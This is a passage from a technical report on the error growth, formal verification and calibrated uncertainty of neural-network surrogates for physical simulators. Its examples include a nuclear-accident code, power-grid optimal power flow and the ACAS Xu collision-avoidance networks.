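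Results from Sankaran and colleagues show that a model's one-step score can be a poor predictor of its stability. They compared their own 9.5-million-parameter network with Walrus, a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The following scores are for simulated convection in a fluid heated from below. Always forecasting the field's average would score about 1.

| Forecast | Small network | Walrus |
|---|---|---|
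| One step | 0.0065 | 0.0059 |
| Average over steps 1 to 20 | 1.44 | 0.10 |
| Average over steps 21 to 60 | 1.17 | 0.64 |

The small network and Walrus have almost equal errors over one step, but over the first twenty steps the small network's error is about fourteen times as large. Sankaran and colleagues attribute the small network's failure to fine-scale structures in the flow that push L above 1. Those structures may explain why convection is difficult to forecast, but most of the small network's early error must come from the network rather than from a limit set by the flow, because Walrus forecast the same flow far better over the same twenty steps.

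The small network did better than Walrus at predicting sound waves scattering in a maze, which are not chaotic. After further training on rollouts, its average error over steps 21 to 60 was 0.027, compared with 0.056 for Walrus. Model size is therefore a poor guide to stability, so developers have to measure stability on the system they care about.

### Growth in the MAAP surrogate

Jeong and colleagues measured the error at each step of their rollouts and averaged it over the test accidents. The reference model's mean RMSE rose about 50-fold, from 0.0016 at the first forecast step to 0.083 at the last. The conventionally trained network's rose from 0.0013 to 0.121.

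Accumulated error accounts for only part of this rise. The first steps are probably easy to predict because little has happened by then in most of the accidents. Over whole accidents, the reference model's average one-step RMSE is 0.0054, and its final rollout error is about fifteen times that.

A fifteenfold increase in error is well below the bound. If ε were 0.0054 and L were 1, the bound after 279 steps would be 1.5. If the errors at different steps were independent and neither grew nor shrank, they would partly cancel and come to about 0.0054 × √279 = 0.09, close to the measured 0.083. The error therefore does not run away in the average accident, but Jeong and colleagues found that the differences in error between accidents widen as the rollout goes on.

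Errors grow partly because conventional training uses only true past states. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy exposure bias. Such training reduces the one-step error in the bound but does not directly limit L. For example, the pressures in the primary system and the pressuriser usually move together. If they drift apart in a forecast, the network's next input is a combination that is very rare in its training data, and nothing in the training ensures a sensible output.

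Jeong and colleagues report a sign of exposure bias in the accident that the conventionally trained network forecast best. That accident stayed close to the training data throughout, yet the average error in its rollout was 0.0053, compared with the network's average one-step error of 0.0030. Some increase would occur even without exposure bias, because errors accumulate in a rollout but not in a one-step test.

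### Choosing the step length

Less changes in five minutes than in an hour, so shorter steps are easier to predict, but a forecast of the same length needs more of them. The one-step errors and ratios in the table are for the conventionally trained network. The failures listed there are for networks trained on some of their own predictions, with a window of ten steps.

| Step | States in 72 hours | Average one-step error | Rolling error divided by one-step error | Scenarios with R² below 0 |
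|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 73 | 0.0070 | 3 to 6 | 1.4% |
| 15 minutes | 289 | 0.0032 | 13 to 16 | 3.2% |
| 5 minutes | 865 | 0.0022 | 38 to 46 | 5.8% |

Going from hourly to five-minute steps multiplies the number of steps by twelve but divides the one-step error by only about three, so the one-step errors of a whole forecast add up to almost four times as much. The ratio in the fourth column rose roughly tenfold. Independent errors would have raised it by a factor of only about √12, or 3.5, so the errors from neighbouring steps must tend to reinforce one another. With conventional training and a window of ten, 29.4% of the five-minute forecasts failed, compared with 9.7% of the 15-minute ones.

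Growth factors for different step lengths are not directly comparable. An L of 1.02 per 15 minutes is the same rate of growth as an L of 1.08 per hour, because 1.02⁴ ≈ 1.08. Changing the step length changes how often the network adds its own error and how often any instability in the network can amplify existing errors, but it doesn't change the growth that comes from the plant's physics.

Hourly steps keep errors down but are too coarse for the crew's timing tolerance. Jeong and colleagues suggest using long steps in quiet phases and short ones during rapid changes, but they have not tested this. The program would also need a reliable way to detect when a rapid change is about to start, or a long step would skip over it.

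A shorter forecast eases the trade-off. Six hours in five-minute steps takes 72 steps, as many as three days in hourly steps, so a crew that needs only the next six hours can probably use the finer resolution.

### Training on the surrogate's own predictions

The most direct remedy for exposure bias is to include the network's own predictions in its training inputs. Scheduled sampling starts with only true states and gradually replaces some of them with predictions.

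Jeong and colleagues mixed a small share of the network's own predictions into its training inputs. Before a training step, the network predicts the last state in a ten-state window from the earlier ones, and the program sometimes substitutes this prediction for the true state. The probability of substitution rises from zero to one half over the first eight passes through the data. The network therefore never trains on more than one predicted state per window, whereas after ten steps of a rollout all ten states are predictions.

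With scheduled sampling, the share of failed scenarios fell from 9.7% to 3.2%, and the average rolling error fell by 38%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of scheduled sampling, because the team also changed the batch size, the maximum number of passes and the rule for stopping early. Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement, because when the team retrained the conventional version with four other random seeds, between 11.2% and 17.2% of scenarios failed, worse than the original 9.7%.

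The drawbacks were small. The average one-step error hardly changed, although slightly fewer forecasts were near-perfect. In one of the twelve combinations of step and window length, the average rolling error rose by 4% instead of falling. The team still chose which version of each network to keep by its one-step error on true states. Choosing by rollout error on separate validation scenarios might have improved the forecasts more, because one-step error predicted rollout error poorly in their tuning runs.

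A stronger remedy is to run the network for several steps during training and adjust it to reduce the errors along the whole run. Because this accounts for each prediction's effect on later ones, it penalises a large L as well as a large ε. Sankaran and colleagues compared several versions on a simulation of turbulent gas, using the same error scale as for convection. Their scheduled sampling also adjusts the network through eight steps, unlike the version used for MAAP. The "pushforward" method runs eight steps but adjusts the network only for the last one.

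| Training method | One step | Steps 2 to 8 | Steps 27 to 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True states only | 0.147 | 0.380 | 1.02 |
| Scheduled sampling, eight steps | 0.151 | 0.316 | 0.87 |
| Through four steps | 0.149 | 0.319 | 0.93 |
| Through eight steps | 0.160 | 0.319 | 0.90 |
| Pushforward, eight steps | 0.185 | 0.371 | 0.97 |

Every method reduced the error over longer forecasts but worsened this measure of one-step error, in some cases considerably. Scheduled sampling gave the best balance between the two. But an error of 0.87 is only a little better than forecasting the average, so none of the methods produced a useful forecast beyond about 27 steps. Each update in the extra training phase also took about nine times as long as an ordinary one, based on the team's estimated training times for its larger networks.

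Training on longer rollouts can also make a network less accurate in a chaotic system. A small change in the network has a very large effect on the end of a long rollout, which makes it hard for the training program to find a useful adjustment. In experiments on Lorenz-63, Nayanananda and Xie let the length of each training rollout depend on how unstable its starting state was. The trained networks stayed accurate for 4.7 Lyapunov times on average when the maximum length was half a Lyapunov time, but for only 2.0 when it was two Lyapunov times. The longer maximum also changed other aspects of training, such as the weight given to each rollout, so length may not be the only cause. Across 305 training runs on three systems, this adaptive method used more data and computing than a fixed length for each batch, without a consistent gain in accuracy.

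### Noise and sensitivities

Developers can also add small random errors to the inputs during training and keep the true next state as the target. The network then learns to correct small deviations, which lowers L. This takes little extra compute because it needs no rollouts. But unlike random errors, a network's own errors tend to be biased in one direction, as the MAAP surrogate's underestimates are. Too much noise also trains the network to ignore real differences. If 5 K in the core-exit temperature separates an accident that is stabilising from one that is not, noise of 10 K could blur the two. In a chaotic system, where small differences should grow, noise pushes L in the wrong direction.

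These studies provide little evidence that noise helps. Sankaran and colleagues recommend random disturbances of this general kind to stabilize rollouts and note that Walrus uses them, but did not test them in their own network. Walrus's better result on convection could equally come from its size or training data.

In *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling*, Behroozi, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a more targeted remedy, which is to train the network to match the simulator's sensitivities as well as its outputs. A sensitivity is the amount by which an output changes when one input changes slightly. A network with accurate outputs can still have wrong sensitivities, and it will then enlarge or shrink errors by the wrong amount during a rollout. If the sensitivities match, the network enlarges a small error about as much as the simulator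 would.

The sensitivities are hard to get. Behroozi and colleagues compute them by differentiating through the solver, or with a companion program called an adjoint that works backwards through the solver's equations. An old accident code with many abrupt switches may allow neither method. Its developers could rerun it with one input changed at a time, which is practical for a few inputs but not for thousands. They would also have to keep the code's internal state consistent, because a higher pressure, for example, implies a different boiling point.

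### Direct forecasts

A surrogate can avoid feeding back its predictions by making a direct forecast. The network calculates the state six hours ahead from the current readings and the crew's plan in one calculation, with a separate output or a separate network for each lead time. NAMAC forecast its peak fuel temperature this way. Jeong and colleagues list a 2026 surrogate for loss of off-site power that produces all 1,725 steps of its forecast at once. For the director deciding when to line up injection, the network could forecast a single number, the crossing time.

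Without feedback, errors don't grow from step to step, but the task is harder because one calculation has to account for everything that happens in six hours, including each action in the plan and its timing. Forecasts for neighbouring lead times may also contradict each other, for example by showing the water level jumping up and down when nothing is being injected. The Lyapunov limit still applies because errors in the starting state have just as long to grow.

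A middle way is for the network to forecast a block of steps at a time and feed back only the end of each block. With blocks of four, a 279-step forecast needs 70 calculations instead of 279. This alone does not guarantee stability. Shaa and colleagues trained their plasma networks to forecast four steps at once, but the vorticity network was still unstable when it ran on its own predictions one step at a time.

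### Restarting from new measurements

In an accident, new readings keep arriving, and the crew can restart the forecast from them. Weather services do this several times a day. If the measurements have an error of at most η, the bound m steps after a restart is

E ≤ η Lᵐ + ε (Lᵐ − 1)/(L − 1).

With η at 0.01, ε at 0.003 and L at 1.02, the bound for a six-hour forecast is 0.016 + 0.091 = 0.11. This bound is the same whether the crew restarts at hour 3 or hour 60 of the accident, whereas a single rollout from the start would have a bound of 37 by the end. But frequent restarts do not make a distant forecast more accurate. A forecast of hour 72 made at hour 3 still covers 69 hours, and a crew choosing between plans at hour 3 cannot wait for later readings.

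Restarting also brings sensor errors into a network trained on exact MAAP states. With a window of ten 15-minute steps, one false reading stays in the input for two and a half hours. If a sensor fails, the program has to fill the gap, most likely with the surrogate's own prediction, and errors in that variable start to accumulate again. Developers therefore need to include such faults in both the training data and the tests.

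The program doesn't have to choose between the reading and the forecast. It can combine them in proportion to how reliable each is, a technique known as data assimilation. In the simplest case, with a forecast x_f, a reading z and independent errors with standard deviations σ_f and σ_z, the best estimate is

x = x_f + K(z − x_f), where K = σ_f²/(σ_f² + σ_z²).

If the forecast temperature is 1,200 K with a standard deviation σ_f of 40 K, and the sensor reads 1,260 K with a standard deviation of 20 K, the gain K is 0.8 and the estimate is 1,248 K. The estimate's standard deviation is 18 K, slightly lower than the sensor's. This depends on an accurate σ_f. If developers take σ_f from the surrogate's one-step error and ignore the growth since the last restart, K will be too small, and the estimate will stay close to a forecast that has already drifted.

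## Proving limits on the error

The growth inequality in the last section gives a guarantee only if developers can prove its one-step error ε and growth factor L. A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody thought to test. Proofs about surrogates establish different things, so developers first have to decide what to prove.

The simplest proofs bound the surrogate's output. For example, developers might prove that the forecast core-exit temperature stays below 1,477 K for six hours from any starting state within sensor error of the current readings. Such a proof requires only the network and the range of inputs, but it doesn't show that the forecast is accurate.

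To prove a limit on the surrogate's error, developers also need the reference simulator in a mathematical form they can use in the proof. This is feasible for power grids, whose flow equations are short. It is much harder for MAAP, which is a large program with many conditional rules.

A closed-loop proof covers what happens when an aircraft or plant responds to the network's output, so it needs a model of that response. None of these proofs covers m − p, the difference between the simulator and the plant.

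### Bounding a network with two neurons

Take a network with one input x, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = h₁ − h₂.

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose developers want to prove that y always stays between −0.1 and 0.6. Running the network on a thousand values of x would not prove this, because y could fall outside that range at a value between the ones they tested.

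Interval arithmetic passes whole ranges through the network. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Similarly, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The difference h₁ − h₂ is at least 0 − 0.5 and at most 1 − 0, so y lies between −0.5 and 1. These limits are correct but loose, because the upper one combines the value of h₁ at x = 1 with the value of h₂ at x = 0, and x cannot be 1 and 0 at the same time.

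A tighter method encloses each neuron between two straight lines in x. If a neuron's input z ranges from l (below 0) to u (above 0), then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. Here h₁ is at most x and h₂ is at least α(x − 0.5). With α = 1, y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. For the lower limit, h₁ is at least α(2x − 1) and h₂ is at most x/2. The best slope is now 0.25, which gives 0.25(2x − 1) − x/2 = −0.25. The terms in x cancel, which cannot happen in interval arithmetic because it discards x after the first step.

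The bounds are still loose because each neuron bends at x = 0.5, so the developers can split the input range there. Below 0.5, both neurons are off and y = 0. Above 0.5, both are on and y = (2x − 1) − (x − 0.5) = x − 0.5. The network is a straight line on each side, so its values at the endpoints give the exact output range.

| Method | Proven range of y |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.5 to 1 |
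| Straight-line bounds with the best slopes | −0.25 to 0.5 |
| Straight-line bounds after splitting at 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 (exact) |

Only the last row proves both of the limits the developers wanted.

### Why larger networks cost so much more

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates these steps. It first searches for a counterexample, then tries straight-line bounds over the whole input range. If these are inconclusive, it uses branch and bound, which splits the range in two, bounds each half, discards the parts it has proved and splits the rest again. The program stops when it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. If it runs out of time, it reports "unknown", which is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

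The program can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor, but splitting the input ranges works well only when there are few inputs. With a window of ten steps, the MAAP surrogate takes in 100 continuous values. Halving the range of each value once would produce 2¹⁰⁰ parts, or about 10³⁰. Verifiers can instead split on whether a neuron is on or off, and the amount of computation then depends on how many neurons can switch.

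Mixed-integer programming treats those switches exactly. Each neuron gets a variable b, which must be 0 or 1, and its output h has to satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ub, h ≤ z − l(1 − b).

Setting the switch b to 0 forces h to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces h to equal z. An optimisation program then searches all inputs and switch settings for the largest y. Each neuron doubles the number of settings, so two neurons have four and 150 have about 10⁴⁵. The program can rule out most of them in large groups, but in the worst case the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

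Rollouts are harder to verify because developers have to chain together a copy of the network for each step. Verifying a six-hour forecast in 15-minute steps as a single calculation takes 24 copies. If 150 neurons can switch in each copy, there are 3,600 switches, and a 279-step forecast has 41,850. The straight-line bounds also become looser with depth, because each layer's bounds are calculated from the loose bounds of the layer before.

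### Worst-case limits for power-flow networks

Some of the best evidence on what such proofs can achieve comes from research on power grids. Grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem, which means finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without exceeding the grid's limits. Spyros Chatzivasileiadis and his colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark have spent several years proving limits on the error of neural networks that approximate the solution.

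Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, began with a simplified, linear version of the flow equations. They trained neural networks of 150 neurons for grids of 9 to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They used mixed-integer programming to find the worst violation anywhere in that range, and compared it with the worst among 100,000 sampled cases. Some of the results for line overloads, averaged over five networks per grid, are below.

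| Grid | Worst overload in the samples | Worst overload by optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 118 buses | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| 162 buses | 180.0 MW | 974.1 MW |
| 300 buses | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

Across all the grids, and including generator limits, the worst case was on average 6.7 times the worst sample. Finding it took about five minutes on a laptop. The worst-case inputs may be very rare in practice, so the results don't contradict a low failure rate in testing, but they show that 100,000 samples can be a poor guide to the worst case.

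To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed any neuron that was always on or always off in the samples. This removed more than half of the switches. But a neuron that never switches in 100,000 samples might still switch at inputs between them, and the optimisation would then miss those inputs. Strictly, the result is a guarantee only if a separate bound confirms that the fixed neurons cannot switch.

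The team also proved limits on the networks' error against the true optimum. They added the equations that define the optimum to the problem, so that the program could search for the input where network and optimum differ most. For the 118-bus grid, the largest error in the samples was 35% of a generator's operating range. The worst case was 266%, and the search for it took about 26 minutes. For the 162-bus and 300-bus grids, the program had not finished this search after three hours, although it had found the worst overloads.

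The worst inputs lay at the edges of the training range. When the team trimmed eight percentage points from each end of every load's range, all the worst-case figures for three of the grids fell below a fifth of their original values. Developers of other surrogates could likewise train on a wider range of conditions than the operating envelope.

The full alternating-current equations are harder because they multiply voltages together. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, cite an earlier attempt that could not determine the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, handled a grid with 793 buses by proving upper limits on each violation instead of finding exact answers. They used α,β-CROWN with a time limit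 of 100 or 300 seconds. They also trained some networks with a penalty on the worst violation that linear bounds allowed.

The table gives violations for their networks that predict every voltage in the 793-bus grid. One unit of voltage is the normal voltage.

| Violation | Ordinary training: worst in 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: proven limit | With penalty: worst in 5,000 tests | With penalty: proven limit |
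|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.01 | 53 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Generator power | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

A proven limit of 53 times the normal voltage is useless. The penalty reduced it to 35% of the normal voltage, but grids usually keep voltages within 5% to 10% of normal. The true worst case for that network is between 5% and 35%. Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first complete verification of all operating constraints for such large networks. They mean that they obtained a limit for every constraint, not that the networks satisfy them all. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that the network trained with the penalty never overloads a line.

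Much of the gap probably comes from loose bounds. Even when the team verified the voltage networks on very small ranges of load, the bounds still allowed large violations. The penalty also reduced the 793-bus network's match to active power demand at individual buses from 89.5% to 84.9%, and increased training time from 20 hours to 28.

All these networks treat the grid's layout as fixed. Graph neural networks, whose structure follows the grid's lines and buses, are a natural alternative, but *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) describes their verification as still limited in scope. Most earlier work allowed for uncertainty at the buses but not in the properties of the lines.

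### Carrying a set of states forward

Power-flow networks give an answer in one calculation, but a rolling forecast takes many steps. For these forecasts, developers can propagate a reachable set, which contains every state the surrogate could forecast from a given set of starting states. The usual method starts with a box, which is a range for each variable. A verifier computes a new box that is certain to contain every state the surrogate could forecast one step later, then uses that box as the input for the next step. If the top of the temperature range stays below 1,477 K in all 24 boxes, the surrogate cannot forecast a temperature of 1,477 K or higher within six hours from any starting state in the original box.

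This holds only if the true starting state lies in the box and the developers either know the equipment signals or have repeated the calculation for every possible timeline. If they also have a proven ε, they can widen each box by ε at every step so that the boxes also contain the simulator's states.

Boxes often grow much faster than the set of states inside them. Suppose each step rotates the states of two variables by 45 degrees around a fixed point. If the states start in an upright square, the smallest upright box that holds them after one step is 1.41 times as wide. At the next step the verifier rotates that whole box, including corners the system can never reach. After 24 steps the box is 4,096 times as wide as the original square, although the real set has not grown.

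Developers can reduce the excess width of the computed set by using shapes that rotate with the states, verifying several steps together, or splitting the starting box. All of these need more computation. Rules that start equipment also add computation, because the verifier has to compute both outcomes whenever a set straddles a trigger value. Ten such events could produce 1,024 sets. In a chaotic system, even the exact set eventually becomes too wide to be useful.

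### Contraction certificates

A different approach avoids following sets of states by proving that errors fade. A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories move towards each other at some minimum rate. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, use a closely related property called incremental input-to-state stability. Let x(t) follow the system exactly, and let y(t) follow it with an added disturbance u(t). The system has the property if

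‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ β‖x(0) − y(0)‖e^(−ρt) + γ ∫₀ᵗ e^(−ρ(t−s)) ‖u(s)‖ ds

for some positive constants β, ρ and γ. The first term is the starting error, which fades at rate ρ. The integral adds up the later disturbances, and each of them fades as well.

For a surrogate that works in continuous time, x is the forecast, y is the simulator's trajectory and u is the difference between their rates of change. If u never exceeds ε, the accumulated error never exceeds γε/ρ, however long the forecast. This is the continuous-time version of keeping L below 1.

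To prove contraction, developers look for a distance measure under which every small difference shrinks. They can give some variables more weight than others in this measure. If the largest weight is κ times the smallest, Zhang and colleagues' result gives β = γ = √κ. Suppose ε is 0.2% of a variable's range per hour and errors fade at a rate of 0.1 per hour. The limit on the error is then 2% of the range with equal weights, but 20% when κ is 100, which may be too loose for the decision.

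A verifier can help by bounding the network's slopes, but these bounds can be loose too. In the two-neuron network, the slope of each ReLU is between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the slope of y between −1 and 2 and gives L = 2. The true slope is always 0 or 1. Over 24 steps, a growth factor of 2 multiplies an error by almost 17 million, while a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged.

The proof also has to cover every state the forecast can enter, and the real system has to contract too. If two nearly identical accidents diverge because water reaches the core in time in only one of them, a surrogate forced to contract would wrongly make its forecasts of them converge, and ε would have to be large enough to cover that error. Contraction is more plausible for a plant settling into stable cooling than for one close to core damage.

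Developers can also learn a certificate from example trajectories instead of deriving it. The result is a statistical claim, not a proof for every state. According to Zhang and colleagues, keeping the certificate's chance of failure on a new trajectory below, say, 1% can take tens of thousands of examples when the system has many variables. Their own method, tested on a damped pendulum, allows for a limited mismatch between simulation and reality, but it relies on an assumption about how large that mismatch is. *Safe Data-Driven Control and Dynamical Learning via Constrained Neural Architectures* (Feng and He, 2026) reports stability certificates for learned models of an oscillator and a vehicle with four state variables, both far simpler than a reactor.

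### Error limits from the governing equations

If developers know the governing equations, they can prove a limit on the error of a particular forecast without knowing the true answer. They put the forecast into the equations and measure the residual, which is how far the forecast is from satisfying them.

Suppose the true state x solves Ax = b, and the surrogate gives x̂. The residual is r = b − Ax̂, and because b = Ax, it equals A(x − x̂). If A multiplies the length of every vector by at least σ, then

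‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖r‖/σ.

Reduced-basis methods, which solve the governing equations using a small set of typical solutions, use limits of this kind. Giacomini and Díez would call them reduced-order models, a name they reserve for models that still solve the equations. The limit also applies to a neural network's answer, provided the developers can compute the residual and prove a value for σ.

The limit becomes loose when A amplifies some errors far more than others. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a power line with very low impedance, where a voltage error of 0.01 produces a current error of about 50. If σ were 1 for that grid, the limit on the voltage error would also be about 50, or about 5,000 times the true error.

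For a forecast over time, let the equations be dx/dt = F(x) and the residual r(t) = dx̂/dt − F(x̂). If nearby solutions separate at a rate of at most ℓ, then

‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖ ≤ e^(ℓt)‖x(0) − x̂(0)‖ + ∫₀ᵗ e^(ℓ(t−s)) ‖r(s)‖ ds.

The growth rate ℓ here comes from the physics, so an unstable network's errors appear in the residual. But the limit grows quickly if ℓ is positive. If the surrogate starts with no error, ℓ is 0.1 per hour and the residual is 0.1% of a variable's range per hour, the limit is 0.8% of that range after 6 hours and more than 13 times the range after 72.

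Developers cannot apply this method as it stands to the MAAP surrogate, because MAAP's equations also depend on variables that the surrogate does not forecast. They could check whether a forecast roughly conserves water or energy, which might serve as an alarm but would not prove a limit on the error.

### Collision avoidance in a closed loop

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, shows how a proof can cover the consequences of a network's advice. The system gives one of five instructions every second: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Its designers computed the best instruction for each situation in advance and stored them in a table. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers, while the surrogate networks that approximate it need about 3 MB.

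Most early proofs covered single outputs, such as whether a network orders a turn when another aircraft approaches from straight ahead. Such a proof does not show that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how they move and on later instructions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the aircraft would miss each other, assuming perfect sensors, constant speeds, instant obedience to instructions and an intruder that flies straight.

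They worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. They divided all such states into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, their program computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept the states in which the networks would have given the instruction that led to the near-collision. It repeated this until no states were left or the aircraft were so far apart that the encounter had not yet begun.

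To make this practical, Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. This left a finite number of possible inputs, so the program could run the networks on every one. The method works for networks of almost any size, but only for systems with few inputs.

The program found near-collisions in the rounded system within about a minute, and they also occurred with the original networks. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes on a large server. The proof does not apply to the original networks, though designers could keep the rounding in the finished product. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a near-collision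 when using the original networks.

Random simulation missed many of these cases. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 near-collisions on average. Even 150 million encounters produced no near-collision in which the aircraft's own speed was above 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a near-collision at 882 feet per second.

Other teams have obtained proofs for simpler or more restricted systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports proofs for two notional systems. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a different two-step method for networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. A logical proof first establishes which instructions are safe in each state for an unlimited time. A verifier then checks that the network always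 chooses one of those instructions, without having to trace the aircraft's path through a long encounter.

A similar division might suit automatic control of a plant, if engineers could prove which actions are safe. It would help less with advice to a crew, because a closed-loop proof would need a model of what the crew does. Bak and Tran assume that pilots obey every instruction at once, which would be hard to defend for a control-room crew.

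### How large a network can developers verify?

There seems to be no agreed record for the largest verified network, and size alone would be a poor measure. Researchers have verified image classifiers much larger than the networks described here, but usually only for tiny changes to a single picture. A surrogate needs a proof over its whole operating envelope, or at least over the range of sensor error around the current readings.

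Giraud and colleagues' power-flow network for 793 buses has about 775,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes, and the team set half of them to zero. The 45 ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. Even the smaller of the two fluid-flow surrogates in the last section is about twelve times as large as the power-flow network.

Some design choices would make an accident surrogate easier to verify. α,β-CROWN can handle the operations in attention-based networks like the MAAP surrogate, but each multiplication of two uncertain values loosens the bounds. A small network that forecasts the crossing time directly would not need a chain of 24 copies. Developers could then try to prove, for example, that sensor errors within the stated accuracy never change the forecast time by more than ten minutes. Testing would still have to measure the error against MAAP, but the proof would rule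 out one way the forecast could mislead the crew.

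## Putting calibrated uncertainty on a forecast

A proven limit on the error holds for every input in the range it covers, but for most surrogates such a limit is either infeasible to derive or too wide to use. Developers can make a weaker claim about almost any network, that an interval around its forecast will contain the true value in, say, 95% of cases. They first estimate how uncertain each forecast is, then adjust the widths of the intervals until they contain the true value at the target rate.

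### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose a surrogate forecasts a peak core-exit temperature of 1,450 K. The forecast could be wrong because of noise, which arises when sensors misread the starting state or when the surrogate's inputs leave out something important, such as damage inside the core. It could also be wrong because the training data included too few runs resembling this accident. Statisticians call uncertainty from noise aleatoric and uncertainty from limited data epistemic, and more training runs reduce only the epistemic part.

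Which variation counts as noise depends on the surrogate's inputs. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) trained surrogates on four simulated systems whose equations contain no randomness. In one, a laser sweeps back and forth through an ultracold gas, and the surrogate isn't given the timing of the sweep. If it cannot infer the timing from the state of the gas, part of the outcome will be effectively random for the surrogate, however many runs it trains on.

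Developers can estimate the two parts separately by training several networks that each predict a mean μⱼ and a noise variance vⱼ:

total variance = average of the vⱼ + variance of the μⱼ.

If five networks predict peaks of 1,430, 1,440, 1,450, 1,460 and 1,470 K, the variance of their predictions is 200 K². If each also predicts noise with a standard deviation of 20 K, the noise variance is 400 K² and the total standard deviation is √600, or about 24 K. More training data could bring the total down to 20 K at best.

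Neither part includes the simulator's own error, because all the networks learned from the same simulator. Developers have to add the error budget's allowance for model discrepancy separately.

### Three ways to produce a spread

A Gaussian process is a type of surrogate that calculates its uncertainty from how closely a new case resembles the training cases. Developers choose a function k(x, x′) for the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, which usually falls as the inputs move apart. Write K for the matrix of covariances among the training cases and k* for the list of covariances between those cases and a new case x*. If the training outputs are exact, the variance of the prediction is

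k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ K⁻¹ k*.

If a forecast has a standard deviation of 100 K before training, training on a single run reduces it to 100√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between that run and the accident being forecast. The standard deviation falls to 14 K for a very similar accident (r = 0.99), but only to 87 K for a less similar one (r = 0.5). Kennedy and O'Hagan modelled the discrepancy between simulator and reality with a Gaussian process, so the uncertainty in that discrepancy grew away from the measurements.

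The variance formula does not include the training outputs, so a Gaussian process with an unsuitable kernel k can give a small variance for a forecast that is badly wrong. The exact calculation also needs a matrix with one row and one column for every training example. The 9,900 MAAP runs that Jeong and colleagues used for training yield about 2.8 million examples, and their matrix would take up about 60 terabytes. A Gaussian process that forecasts only the crossing time would need one example per accident, so its matrix would take up less than a gigabyte.

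An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task with different random seeds. The average of their predictions is the forecast, and the standard deviation is the spread. The spread tends to be small where the training data determine the answer and larger elsewhere. But it does not reflect errors that all the networks share. If they all underestimate temperatures in a worsening accident, the spread may be small even though the forecast is too low.

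In the chemistry-surrogate comparison by Janssen and colleagues, ensemble spread tracked error well for some designs and poorly for others. The ensembles of fully connected networks had a correlation between spread and error of 0.51 to 0.82, and they caught over 80% of catastrophic errors (the largest 1%) while flagging under a fifth of predictions. For the two designs that compress the chemistry into a few hidden variables and evolve those, the correlation was never above 0.43, and developers would have to flag far more predictions to catch as many catastrophic errors. In the worst case, the ensemble members typically agreed to within about 2% while their average was wrong by a factor of about 80.

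If rerunning a fifth of the predictions on the slow solver removes 80% of the catastrophic errors, about one in 400 of the remaining predictions is still catastrophically wrong. The test cases came from the same distribution as the training data, and Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that the spread may be less reliable for unfamiliar inputs.

Developers can also train a network to produce a suitable spread directly. The network receives random numbers along with its usual inputs, so each run gives a slightly different forecast. For M such forecasts xⱼ and a true value y, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

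CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xⱼ − y| − (1/2M²) Σ Σ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

A lower score is better. The first term raises the score when the forecasts are further from the true value, and the second lowers it when they differ more from each other. If the true temperature is 1,420 K and two forecasts are both 1,400 K, the score is 20. Forecasts of 1,400 and 1,440 K score 10, while forecasts of 1,300 and 1,540 K score 60. Training therefore favours a spread about as large as the errors.

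Greenbury and colleagues compared networks trained on a version of this score with flow matching, a generative method that turns random noise into a forecast through many small steps. With the same model size and computing budget, flow matching took more than forty times as long to produce each forecast, which could matter to a crew comparing 343 plans.

### Testing coverage, width and lead time

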